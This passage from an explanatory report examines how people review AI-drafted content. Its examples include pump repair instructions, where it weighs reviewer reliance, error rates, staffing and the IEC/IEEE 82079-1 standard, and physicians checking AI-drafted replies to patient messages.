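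Asking how sure the person is may be the most useful part. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 trials in which 27 participants had first given an answer that differed from the AI system's. They switched to its answer in 81.8 per cent of trials when their confidence was lowest and 35.9 per cent when it was highest. The firm could send drafts to a more experienced colleague when the engineer is unsure and disagrees with the AI system, because the engineer will probably switch to the system's answer.

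A short note might take a minute per draft. Writing a full answer first would take as long as leading, so the firm should require a full answer only for decisions where an error could injure someone. The notes also show the firm how often its engineers abandon a right answer for a wrong one.

### Show sources and uncertainty

Putting the relevant manual passage beside each instruction makes a draft easier to check, but it also makes the draft more persuasive. Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) with 46 dermatology physicians, who made 736 decisions. The physicians answered each question alone, saw an AI system's answer with its sources, and judged whether each source supported that answer. They could then change their own answer.

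Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. Much depended on whether they thought that at least one source supported the AI system:

| What the physician did | At least one source seemed to support the AI system | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice after a wrong first answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
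| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

The pattern makes sense, although the numbers in the bottom row are small and the researchers did not assign good and bad sources at random. On questions that three physicians rated, the AI system was right 92.9 per cent of the time when most of them saw a supporting source, and 65.8 per cent when they did not. Relying on an answer with apparent support is therefore usually reasonable, but it leaves a reviewer with little protection when a source only seems to support a wrong answer.

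Explanations can have a similar effect. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI-written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors. In another experiment it cites, biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove that harm. The machinery firm would do better to show the reviewer the original passage, with the pump model and manual edition, than a fluent paragraph on why the draft is right.

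Sources do little to reveal what a draft leaves out. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on legal drafting, argues that nothing in a document points to a missing authority or fact, so a reviewer can find it only by redoing the work. This is slightly overstated, since reviewers who know the subject do catch some omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions in AI-drafted patient messages. An engineer who has noted "isolate the power first" before reading the draft is more likely to notice that the draft doesn't mention it.

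Several of the graders in the co-design study also wanted to see the AI system's confidence scores, so that they could start with the answers that had the lowest scores. Sterz and colleagues report that the benefits of confidence scores have been inconsistent. A score can guide the order of review if it measures whether the answer is right, but reviewers should check dangerous instructions whatever the score.

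### Require a reason for approval as well as rejection

Many review screens let reviewers approve with one click but make rejecting more work. In a study by Beck and colleagues, participants in half the groups had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong, while marking a figure as correct took no extra work. These participants made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. They also changed fewer figures that were already right, so their overall accuracy was 68 per cent, against 66 per cent in the other groups. That gap disappeared once the researchers allowed for other differences between participants. A firm that tracked only overall accuracy would not have noticed that reviewers were accepting more wrong figures.

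Having to justify a rejection may also discourage it. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after an override may let a bad output stand if they think they can't explain their objection well. The firm can even out the effort by asking for a reason for approvals as well as rejections. The engineer selects the passage that supports the riskiest instruction when approving, or the instruction that looks wrong when rejecting. Someone can work out the correction later. One group of graders in the co-design study similarly proposed separating finding errors from fixing them.

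A reviewer who spends a minute writing each reason will need two hours for 120 drafts. None of these experiments tested whether requiring a reason for approval helps reviewers catch more errors, so the firm should test this on some of its drafts first. Given a free-text box, reviewers will probably just write "looks fine". Even honest reasons can be poor. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, when radiology residents changed only how confident they were after seeing AI output, their main reason was that they trusted the output more than their own first judgement.

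### Set the time per item

Time pressure makes reviewers rely more on the AI system, as Rosbach and colleagues found with the pathology experts. The hurried experts did not abandon correct assessments for wrong advice more often, but the resulting errors were larger. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people who spent longer on the task caught more errors and were more accurate once the analysis allowed for other differences, although they also wrongly changed more correct figures.

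*Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows how many errors a partial check can miss, although the reviewer in its test was an AI model. The model checked drafts based on company accounts and could look up one line at a time. It caught none of the planted errors with no look-ups, 32 per cent with one, 48 per cent with three, and 100 per cent with all nine. The test counted each look-up as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. A full check therefore took 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 4.5 per cent of drafts were wrong (27 minutes divided by 600).

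Suppose that the machinery firm's engineers need six minutes per draft: one to record their own view, four to check the draft against its sources, and one to give a reason. At $40 an hour, this is the $4 per review in the earlier cost comparison. If 120 drafts arrive each day, the work takes:

120 × 6 minutes = 720 minutes = 12 hours

One engineer cannot review all 120 drafts in a day. An engineer who can spend six hours a day on review has time for 60. If the firm assigns all 120 to that engineer anyway, each draft gets three minutes. The note and the reason take two of them, which leaves one minute for the check.

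The firm needs two engineers with six hours each, and a third to cover illness and holidays, or it has to reduce the queue. If half of the replies are about delivery dates and the head of service exempts these from review, one engineer could review the other 60. If nobody openly decides which replies to exempt, the engineer will skim some of them instead of reviewing them properly.

### Protect the right to refuse

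Reviewers might avoid using a power that seems to put them at odds with their employer. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals from the Joint Research Centre's experiment, who saw their role as representing the employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted more guidance on when to override an AI system, and feedback on whether the decisions had turned out well. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Centre's summary, therefore recommends training, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and clear guidelines on overriding.

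A written rule is easier to act on than general permission. The firm could tell engineers to refuse any draft that gives a pressure without a source for that exact pump model, and to refuse whenever they have not had time to check. It should also remove conflicting targets, such as a bonus based on the number of cases closed, because engineers would then lose money with every refusal. Paying for accuracy instead may not help much. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, a small bonus for the most accurate 10 per cent had no clear effect.

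The people who refuse most often may be the firm's best reviewers. In that experiment, participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than enthusiasts and were more accurate overall, although they also wrongly rejected more correct figures. A manager who speeds up the queue by taking an engineer who often refuses off review could reduce the share of errors caught.

Refusals make customers wait, and some will be mistaken or unfair. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment overrode the fair system partly to suit their own preferences, so someone should look for patterns in who refuses what. None of these experiments measured how much the catch rate rises when overseers are protected from dismissal, as they are under the EU's rules for platform workers.

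### Add a second reviewer

Having a second engineer review every draft would double the firm's daily review time from 12 hours to 24. The gain depends on how much the two engineers' mistakes overlap, as it does when two people confirm a biometric match. The table uses the rates from the earlier cost comparison and assumes that neither engineer fixes a draft the other has spoiled.

| Arrangement | Wrong replies per 1,000 |
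|---|---|
| One reviewer | 41 |
| Two reviewers whose misses are independent | 31 |
| Two reviewers, where the second catches only 30 per cent of what the first missed | 41 |

In the best case, the firm pays $4,000 for a thousand extra reviews and avoids 10 wrong replies, at about $400 each. In the worst case, it pays the same and gains almost nothing, because the second engineer spoils nearly as many drafts as they correct. The worst case is quite likely if both engineers read the same persuasive draft.

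The firm can get more from a second reviewer by choosing a different kind of person and giving them fewer drafts. Wrong AI estimates barely changed the advanced radiology residents' judgements, so a senior engineer might spend two hours a day checking the 20 most dangerous drafts that junior colleagues have approved. The senior engineer could instead answer the customer's question before seeing the draft and then compare the two, which is a better way to find a missing step. If a full answer takes 24 minutes, two hours would cover five drafts.

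## A worked case: technical instructions drafted by AI

Suppose that the machinery firm's engineer has traced the pump's shutdowns to an overheating seal. The customer's own mechanic will do the repair and asks for instructions. The AI system searches the manuals and drafts twelve steps:

1. Stop the pump and let it cool.
2. Switch off the electrical supply and lock the switch.
3. Close the valves on both sides of the pump.
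4. Release the pressure and drain the casing.
5. Remove the guard and disconnect the coupling.
6. Unbolt the casing cover.
7. Take out the old seal.
8. Clean the shaft and check it for damage.
9. Fit the new seal.
10. Refit the cover and tighten its eight bolts to 25 Nm.
11. Reconnect the coupling and refit the guard.
12. Open the valves, vent the air, restore the supply and check for leaks.

Newton metres (Nm) measure torque, the turning force on a bolt. This example procedure leaves out details that a real one would need. Under Wulf and colleagues' rule for operating instructions, a person must approve the draft before the mechanic sees it. The firm still has to decide what that person should check the draft against, and which mistakes someone else should remove beforehand.

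### How a fluent draft goes wrong

Any of these four mistakes would leave the draft as readable as before:

| Mistake | In the draft | What could happen | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong torque | Step 10 gives 52 Nm | The bolts strip or the cover cracks | The torque table for this pump |
| Missing isolation | Step 2 is absent | The motor starts while the mechanic is handling the coupling | A list of the job's hazards, written before reading the draft |
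| Part from another model | Step 9 names the seal for a similar pump | The seal fits but soon fails in the customer's liquid | The parts list for this serial number |
| Wrong order | Step 6 comes before step 4 | Hot liquid sprays out when the cover comes loose | The approved procedure, or a trial on a pump |

An AI system can write a wrong step as smoothly as a right one, without the vague wording or unfinished sentences that often reveal a careless human writer. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Epistemic Stability* that AI errors tend to follow the conventions of the field, so they look credible to a reviewer who has no independent source to check them against.

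AI models make similar mistakes when they give advice on repairing consumer devices. *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI models on 991 questions from Reddit, of which 335 were about phones, 306 about computers and 350 about recovering lost data. Technicians with over ten years' experience wrote reference answers, and another AI model, GPT-5.4 mini, scored the responses.

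GPT-5.4 did best overall, with a combined score of 0.84 out of 1 on data recovery in English. But on phone repair, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 all scored below 0.25 for safety, meaning the judge marked fewer than a quarter of their answers safe. More complete answers were not necessarily safer. Claude 4.6, the weakest on safety, often gave too little warning about batteries, liquid damage and power faults. GPT-5.4 sometimes got the order wrong, recommending disk repair tools before the user had copied the failing drive.

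The exact scores should be treated with some caution. The judge came from the same model family as the winner. It saw the technicians' answers only when it scored correctness, so the safety scores depend on its own assessment of what is safe. The models answered each question once and could not ask for more details. Most models did worse in Bangla than in English, which suggests a firm should review its translated instructions separately.

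Instructions written by people also benefit from a second reader. When other technicians checked the 991 reference answers, they revised 31, about 3 per cent, mostly to make the steps clearer or more detailed.

### A real step for the wrong situation

The mechanic might write back that the pump now hums but doesn't turn, a symptom the firm's troubleshooting flowchart doesn't cover. The AI system should reply that no documented step applies and pass the question to an engineer, but it might instead pick the nearest step in the flowchart.

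Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues (2026), in *DIAGFLOWBENCH*, measured how often this happens. They turned 50 fault-finding flowcharts from a manufacturer into 1,676 synthetic conversations and gave ten AI models the full flowchart each time. In half of the conversations, the operator's messages always matched a branch of the flowchart. The other half also included messages that matched none. The models responded to these as follows:

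| Response | Range across the ten models |
|---|---|
| Recognised that no step applied | 27.4–81.3% |
| Chose a real step that did not apply | 15.7–67.4% |
| Invented a step | 2.2–8.6% |

When the message fit the flowchart, the models chose the right next step 70.1 to 85.0 per cent of the time. On the turn after a mistake of either kind, the rate was only 1.0 to 9.1 per cent. A mechanic who continues the conversation after one bad answer will therefore probably get another.

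The models were good at spotting unrelated questions, and one recognised 98.5 per cent of them. They did worst on symptoms that resembled those in the flowchart but had no branch in it. Telling the models that their only task was to spot such messages reduced the errors, but a substantial number remained. The ten models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, are well behind today's best, so current systems may do better. The test also used synthetic conversations.

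The wrong step is hard for the reviewer to catch because it does appear in the manual. If the firm's software checks that every step is in the manual, this one will pass, and the source shown beside it will be real. The engineer therefore has to compare the draft with the mechanic's message as well as the manual.

### Drafting from the design data

A firm can reduce invented facts by limiting what the AI system may write about. D'Souza, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Assembly Instruction Generation from CAD Models Using Grounded Large Language Models*, describe a prototype system that does this for assembly instructions. It works in six stages:

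1. Software reads a design file in STEP, a standard format for exchanging 3D designs, and builds a structured record of the parts, their quantities and materials, how they connect, and any torque.
2. A conventional algorithm works out the order of assembly from the connections. If more than one part could come next, it marks the choice as ambiguous. If the connections contradict each other, it logs the problem and produces an order only to help someone find the fault.
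3. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, writes one sentence for each step.
4. Software adds a diagram.
5. Automatic checks attach flags to doubtful steps.
6. A person reviews the result and cannot export the finished PDF until every required flag is resolved.

Each writing call gives the model the step's number, the total number of steps, the parts involved (with name, quantity, part number and material), the connections between them, and any safety warnings already on record. The model never receives the design file. It must write one imperative sentence, copying part names, quantities and torques exactly and adding no other facts or safety advice.

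In one example, the call lists four stainless steel M4 hex bolts and a torque of 2.5 Nm. The model is allowed to tell the reader to tighten the four bolts to 2.5 Nm, but not to say which spanner to use. These rules are only instructions in a prompt, and D'Souza and colleagues acknowledge that a model can break them.

The first automatic checks search part names for certain words. They flag a bolt, screw or nut if the record contains no torque for it. A motor, battery or cable triggers a warning to disconnect the power, and other words trigger warnings about sharp edges or pressure. A model from the same family as the one that drafted the instructions then looks for missing safety information, ambiguous language, missing parts and inconsistent quantities.

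The reviewer can edit any sentence, reorder the steps, and resolve or add flags. If the reviewer changes the order, the new order replaces the computed one.

### What the test covered

D'Souza and colleagues tested the system once, on a small assembly of six parts: a base plate, a motor bracket, a motor, a set of four bolts, a coupler and a cover. The run took about half a minute. The steps followed the order that the stored connections required, and the bolt instruction had the right quantity and torque.

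The run also produced a false electrical warning for the motor bracket because the part's name contains the word "motor", although a bracket is normally just a piece of metal. One such warning does little harm, but a reviewer who dismisses dozens of them may dismiss a real one too.

The test was very limited. The assembly was built into the software, so the system did not have to read a design file. Its handling of ambiguous assembly orders was not tested, because only one order was possible. Nobody planted errors to see whether the flags or the reviewer would catch them, and nobody checked whether the parts could physically move into place in that order. The run shows that the stages work together, but it did not measure how often the drafts contain errors or how often the reviewer catches them.

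The design also leaves some gaps that more testing would not close:

- The torque check finds a missing value but not a wrong one. If someone enters 25 Nm in the design data instead of 2.5, the model is supposed to copy it exactly.
- The ban on extra safety advice prevents invented warnings, but it also prevents the model from mentioning a real hazard that nobody recorded. In the seal repair, the name "casing cover" would trigger no electrical warning, although the mechanic must have the power off before touching it.
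- The export lock depends on flags. As described, it would not stop someone from exporting a draft that had no flags and that nobody had read.

Repair is harder than assembly in this respect. A design file describes the pump's parts, but not the condition of a pump that is hot, full of liquid and connected to the mains. The steps for making it safe must come from another source.

### When several drafts agree

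A person can try to check a draft by asking the AI system for another and seeing whether the two match. Freeman and colleagues, who work for the heating and cooling company Trane Technologies, tested a version of this and four other ways of making GPT-5's output more consistent. They ran each method 100 times, and each time GPT-5 judged whether the result was better or worse than its answer to a plain prompt.

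| Method | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add structured data about each component | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Divide the work among four specialised agents | 80 | 19 | 1 |
| Add a glossary of technical terms | 77 | 22 | 1 |
| Repeat until two answers in a row are similar | 75 | 18 | 7 |
| Extract the facts first, then write from those alone | 34 | 25 | 41 |

Repeating the question helped less than adding data about the equipment, perhaps because two similar answers can leave out the same thing. If both drafts of the seal procedure omit the isolation step, comparing them won't reveal the omission and will make it look deliberate.

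The best method told the model what each component was, its normal range and what it depended on, much as the assembly system supplies part names and torques. In the worst method, the model wrote from a list of extracted facts without the original request, and left out requirements such as monitoring and security. In the assembly system, the model that writes the steps likewise has no information about hazards the first stage missed.

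These results don't measure how many errors the methods remove. The tasks were a software project plan, a computer outage and faults in heating and cooling systems, so none was a repair procedure. The 100 runs of each method all used the same prompt, and there were no correct answers to compare the results with. The judge may also have preferred the longer answers that the extra data produced. A person who reviewed 20 of the runs with added data agreed that their answers were more useful, but found the judge somewhat lenient towards wordy answers.

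### What the international standard requires

The main international standard on instructions is IEC/IEEE 82079-1, *Preparation of information for use (instructions for use) of products* (2019). It applies to products from cans of paint to industrial plants, and covers maintenance, troubleshooting and repair as well as assembly. None of its clauses is specifically about AI, but its requirements for the instructions and the process of producing them apply whether a person or an AI writes the first draft.

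The standard requires that tasks related to information for use "shall be assigned to competent persons", as quoted by MadCap Software, which makes tools for technical writers. A competent person is someone whose training, qualifications or experience gives them the knowledge and skills for a specified task. Read literally, the rule allows a firm to draft the seal procedure with an AI system, but the firm must still assign the task to a person. That person's competence has to match the task, so an engineer who knows the firm's software but has never worked on a pump may not qualify.

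Fleischer's *Information for use of products* lists seven principles that instructions must meet: completeness, minimalism, correctness, conciseness, consistency, comprehensibility and accessibility. A missing isolation step violates completeness, and the unnecessary warning on the motor bracket arguably violates minimalism.

The standard also covers the choice of information sources, risk management, version control, and review, editing and testing. Its guidance on evaluation includes a desk check and an empirical check of whether the instructions work. Fleischer explains that the evaluation for consumer products should include a trial with people who have not used the product or its instructions before. The pump's mechanic is a skilled worker, so a trial with another mechanic would be more informative than one with newcomers.

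A firm can apply the standard directly, and committees that write standards for particular products can refer to it. IEC/IEEE marked it for revision in June 2023, so a firm should check which edition is current.

### From request to release

The following procedure turns these requirements into a sequence for the seal repair. The posts are examples, but each decision needs one named person.

| Step | Who does the work | Who decides |
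|---|---|---|
| Fix the authoritative sources | A product engineer collects the manual, parts list and torque table for this pump | The product engineer, on which editions count |
| Draft the steps | The AI system, from those sources | The head of service, who has already decided which topics it may draft |
| Check the values | Software compares part numbers, quantities, torques and pressures with the sources | The product engineer, on which rules the software applies and what to do about a mismatch |
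| Review the repair steps | A qualified support engineer, against the sources and the customer's request | The support engineer |
| Review the isolation and restart steps | A safety specialist | The safety specialist |
| Try the steps on a pump, if the hazard warrants it | A service technician in the firm's workshop | The safety specialist, on whether a trial is needed; the technician can stop it at any time |
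| Sign | The support engineer, once the earlier steps are complete | The support engineer, on whether the instructions go out |
| Record the version | The document controller | The document controller, on whether the record is complete |
| Withdraw the instructions if they are wrong | Any engineer can suspend them immediately | The head of service, on withdrawal; a corrected version goes through the whole procedure again |

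The product engineer has to decide first which sources the AI system should use, because they may conflict. If the manual gives 25 Nm for the cover bolts and a later service bulletin gives 30 Nm, the AI system might use either value, and the draft would not show that there were two.

#### Checking values by software

Railway engineers already use software to check safety-critical data. In 2019, a French high-speed train took a turnout at 165 km/h where the limit was 100. The investigators recommended that assessors of such data use verification, testing and formal proof. In *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language*, Lecomte and Germain (2026) describe how their company, CLEARSY, is developing such checks for ETCS, the European train control system.

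Claude, an AI model, drafted CLEARSY's rules and some of the supporting code. Separate software then applies the rules to the data, and people review the results. One rule requires certain track beacons to be at least 5 metres apart, and the software reports any pair that breaks it. In the pump procedure, a similar rule could require every torque to match the torque table's value for that pump model.

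Software can only check what someone has written a rule for. Lecomte and Germain listed 147 rules from the ETCS specifications. The available data was enough to check 43 of them, and the company had written 22. Most of the others needed a simulation of the train's computer, a full decoding of the beacons' messages, or knowledge of how railways operate. Similarly, a pump draft that passes the software check may have the right torques but lack an isolation step.

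An AI system that writes the checking rules can also misread a specification. CLEARSY therefore has people compare each rule with the clause it comes from. This approach is a useful model, but CLEARSY has not yet published results from the review to show whether the reviewers catch the mistakes.

#### Reviewing against the sources

The support engineer reads the mechanic's message and notes the main steps and hazards before opening the draft. The engineer then checks each step in the draft against the manual for the pump's serial number, because a procedure for the wrong pump can still make sense when read on its own.

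The safety specialist does the same for the isolation and restart steps, so nobody has to judge both the repair and its hazards. Both reviewers must see the whole procedure, though, because locking a switch in step 2 won't protect anyone if the mechanic restores the power in a later step before refitting the guard.

#### Trying the steps

A trial is worth running when a mistake could injure someone or when the firm has never issued the procedure before. A change to a delivery address on the form doesn't need one. The trial comes after the review, because a technician who follows an unreviewed draft faces the same hazards as the customer's mechanic.

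The trial can reveal a missing tool, a bolt the technician cannot reach, or a part that will not fit. It may not reveal a torque that is slightly too low, because the joint can hold for an hour in the workshop and leak after a month. The trial therefore does not replace the check against the torque table.

#### Recording and withdrawing a version

The record should contain the pump's model and serial number, the editions of the sources, the AI model's version, the original draft, every change, the names of those who approved it, and the customers who received it. D'Souza and colleagues note that instructions easily stop matching a design once it is revised. If the firm later changes the torque from 25 to 30 Nm, it can use the record to find every customer who received the old figure.

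Reviewers' corrections could also help the AI system write better drafts. The assembly system does not reuse them, and D'Souza and colleagues warn that reusing them could reinforce a reviewer's mistake. If the source was wrong, it is safer to correct it first, so that later drafts start from the right value.

If someone in a workshop has already printed the file, deleting it from the firm's website leaves the printed copy in place. The firm has to contact the mechanic directly, say which step is wrong and ask whether the work has begun.

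### How many faulty drafts get through

A small error rate per step adds up over a long procedure. Suppose that each of the twelve steps has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that a draft contains at least one error is:

1 − 0.99¹² = 0.114, or about 11.4 per cent

If the reviewers catch and fix 70 per cent of the faulty drafts, the firm sends out 3.4 per cent of all drafts with an error (11.4 × 0.3). If software first removes half of the step errors, each step is wrong 0.5 per cent of the time, and 5.8 per cent of drafts are faulty before review. With the same catch rate, about 1.8 per cent are still faulty after review.

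Reviewers may catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, because the software removes the ones that are easiest to check. Suppose half the errors are wrong values and half are missing steps. Reviewers catch 90 per cent of the wrong values and 50 per cent of the missing steps, or 70 per cent overall. If the software removes all the wrong values, the catch rate falls to 50 per cent, even though the reviewers are as careful as before. If they also relax because the software has already approved the draft, it might fall to 40 per cent.

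| Arrangement | Faulty drafts sent per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| No checks | 114 |
| Review with a 70% catch rate | 34 |
| Software, then review with a 70% catch rate | 18 |
| Software, then review with a 50% catch rate | 29 |
| Software, then review with a 40% catch rate | 35 |

In the last row, the firm has added a useful check but sends out a slightly larger number of faulty instructions than it did without the check. These figures leave out correct drafts that the reviewers spoil. At the 1 per cent false correction rate used earlier, those would add about 9 faulty instructions to each row with a review.

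The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Freeman and colleagues point out that if a model misunderstands something early on, the later steps that depend on it tend to fail together. If each of the twelve steps has a 1 per cent error rate, at most 12 per cent of drafts could be faulty (12 × 1 per cent). But the errors could instead all fall in the same drafts, for instance because the AI system had opened the manual for another pump. Then only 1 per cent of drafts would be faulty, but all twelve steps in each of them would be wrong.

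A draft written from the wrong manual could be harder to catch than one with a single wrong figure, since its parts, torques and order of steps would all agree. The software would catch the error only if it compared the draft with the manual for the customer's serial number, instead of the manual the AI system used. The firm should also measure its reviewers' catch rate on drafts that have already passed the software check, because those are the ones they will see.

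## When a person passes AI output on to someone else

The customer's mechanic can check a drafted seal procedure against the pump in front of him, but a patient who receives a wrong answer about her medicine usually has no way to check it. She sees a message from her doctor, so she will probably act on it, even if an AI wrote the first draft.

A doctor who passes AI output on to a patient is a mediator between the AI system and the person it affects. Like any reviewer, a mediator has to judge whether the output is right. They must also fit it to the recipient, since advice to rest for a week may be medically sound but useless to someone who would lose her job by following it. The doctor also answers for the message, because the patient knows of nobody else who had a part in it.

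Much of the evidence comes from patient portals, the secure services patients use to message their doctors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that more than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians with these messages.

### Three ways to use a draft

A mediator can pass on an AI system's draft unchanged, rewrite it, or use it as background for their own answer. In an example from Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug asked about constant nausea. The AI system's draft suggested that the drug might require changes to her diet. A physician replaced this with a question asking whether she might be pregnant.

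| Role | What a physician could do with this draft | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Passing on | Send it as it is | The patient changes her diet and nobody asks about pregnancy |
| Rewriting | Keep any useful sentences and change the rest | The physician corrects what the draft says but overlooks what it leaves out |
| Using as background | Read it, then write a separate answer | The physician already suspects the drug because the draft blamed it |

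A physician who passes on or rewrites an AI draft is reviewing, while one who uses it as background is leading. Even then, having already seen the AI's answer may influence the physician.

Software can easily record the first two roles, but not the third. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied customer service staff on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, who could send an AI suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it. On an average day, a member of staff sent a suggestion unchanged in about 22 per cent of chats and edited a suggestion in 7 per cent. For the remaining chats, the records do not show whether staff ignored the suggestion or read it and answered in their own words. An organisation that counts only the suggestions its staff send will therefore underestimate the AI system's influence.

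### What reaches the patient

In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether physicians would catch errors in AI-drafted replies. As PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington each reviewed drafts for 18 patient messages in a simulation. Four drafts were faulty:

- One misspelt the name of a medicine.
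- One gave out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

The physicians thought well of the drafts but did badly on the faulty ones:

| What they thought of the drafts | What they did with the faulty drafts |
|---|---|
| 75% considered them safe to use | They missed two thirds of the errors on average |
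| 90% considered them trustworthy | 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts without any edits |
| 70% considered them accurate | One physician in 20 corrected all four |

These opinions are easier to understand given that 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error. But a physician who misses an error cannot take it into account when rating the drafts, so a hospital that asks its doctors whether the drafts are safe will learn mainly about the errors they noticed.

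Editing a draft is also poor evidence that someone has checked it. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error and at most nine sent the draft unedited, so at least four edited each faulty draft and left the error in. The error in the child's case was especially hard to catch because the advice about stomach viruses would have been reasonable for a different child. Medical Economics reports that only five physicians noticed the error.

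Biro's simulation may exaggerate how readily physicians pass drafts on. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a live pilot in which physicians used 17.5 per cent of the drafts and sent only 2.6 per cent with little or no editing. Biro's physicians were also not writing to real patients, whose histories they might have remembered. The simulation is still a clear warning, but with only 20 participants and four errors, a hospital cannot use it to estimate what share of errors its own physicians would catch.

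An earlier study tested GPT-4's draft replies to messages from 100 invented cancer patients. Mass General Brigham reported in 2024 that 58 per cent of the drafts were acceptable without editing and that 7 per cent would have been unsafe if sent unedited. Because the study tested an early AI drafting system, its figures are a poor guide to the error rates of current systems.

Newer systems write better drafts. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) used 51 messages to compare drafts from Epic, a supplier of health records software, with drafts from two systems that a hospital managed itself. Clinicians rated the drafts from the hospital's systems higher and expected to edit them less. The drafts improved more in completeness and empathy than in correctness, and clinicians still had occasional concerns about the medical recommendations.

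### When to discard a draft

A draft saves time only if reading, checking and correcting it takes less time than writing a reply. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated how much correction drafts would need. They started with 146,000 messages from patients of a large rural health system, paired with clinicians' replies. They used about 144,000 pairs to train AI models and built three test sets of 100 to 300 messages each from the rest.

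For each test message, software compared an AI draft with a clinician's reply, sentence by sentence. It counted what the two had in common and what the clinician would have to add or delete. On this measure, the best models reduced editing by 25 to 26 per cent, while using another clinician's reply as the draft reduced it by 24 per cent.

Clinicians also disagree about what to write, so a low score doesn't prove that a draft is bad. The measure relies on clinicians editing each draft until it matches what they would have written. Many will accept less than that, as Biro's physicians did, which saves time but may leave errors in the reply.

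The drafts left out much of what the clinicians wrote and added much that they didn't. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best commercial model in the test, covered 43 per cent of what the clinicians wrote, but only 20 per cent of its own text matched anything in their replies. Three smaller models, used without special instructions or training, asked about symptoms in 2 per cent of replies, compared with 36 per cent for clinicians, and gave a medical assessment in 89 per cent, compared with 34 per cent. Editing the wording doesn't fix a premature diagnosis, so the clinician has to delete it and work out what to ask.

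Seegmiller and colleagues did not time anyone, but Tim Burdick, a physician and co-author, told Dartmouth that changing 75 per cent of a draft may take longer than writing from scratch. He guesses that drafts will bring a substantial benefit only once physicians need to edit less than 30 per cent of the text.

As an invented example, suppose that a reply takes four minutes to write and a draft takes one and a half minutes to read and check. Suppose also that replacing part of the draft takes as long as writing that part from scratch.

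| Share of the draft replaced | Time with the draft | Compared with writing from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.5 + 1.2 = 2.7 minutes | 1.3 minutes saved |
| 62.5% | 1.5 + 2.5 = 4 minutes | No difference |
| 75% | 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 minutes | 0.5 minutes lost |

Before checking the draft in detail, the physician should decide whether to discard it, since checking is the slow part. Two reasons to discard it are visible almost at once. The draft may answer a question the patient did not ask, or it may give advice when the physician first needs more information.

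Discarded drafts also take time to read. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 professionals at a New York health system, who used 19.4 per cent of drafts. The AI also produced drafts for the 80 per cent of messages that received no reply. If a physician uses one draft in five and spends 15 seconds glancing at each of the others, the four discarded drafts take a minute, which uses up most of the 1.3 minutes saved on the fifth. A hospital could avoid much of this waste by producing a draft only when someone asks for one.

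Researchers have found that AI drafts have mixed effects on clinicians' time. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per reply, which reviewing and editing might offset. In one trial that Hu and colleagues summarise, physicians spent longer reading, took just as long to reply and wrote longer messages. In another study, clinicians saved no time but reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion. Those are benefits, but a hospital shouldn't treat them as spare time and give clinicians more messages to answer.

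### When a person should take over

In the message studies, nothing reached the patient until a person sent it. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a later experiment on Taobao in which Alibaba removed this safeguard for some customers. An AI agent talked directly to customers with standard problems, while a customer service worker supervised and could take over.

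In August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 647 workers to two groups. The 345 in the control group handled every chat themselves. The other 302 supervised the AI agent's chats and handled the rest. A chat could pass from the AI agent to the worker because a monitoring algorithm flagged it or because the worker decided to step in. Wang and colleagues compared the 17 days of the experiment with the two weeks before it, using 680,676 chats. Only 5.8 per cent of these were simple enough for the AI agent.

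With the AI agent, these simpler chats became about 15 per cent shorter, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. The main analysis found no significant change in how many customers came back with the same problem within seven days, although an hour-by-hour version found an increase. The supervising workers' other chats became about 2 per cent shorter and were rated 0.09 points higher, apparently because the workers switched between chats less often. Across all chats, duration fell by about 3 per cent and ratings did not change significantly, so a manager who looked only at the overall rating would have missed the lower ratings from the AI agent's customers.

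Wang and colleagues then sorted the 11,069 chats that the AI agent had handled by whether and why a worker took over. They matched each with a similar chat from the control group:

| What happened | Share of chats | Duration | Rating | Repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
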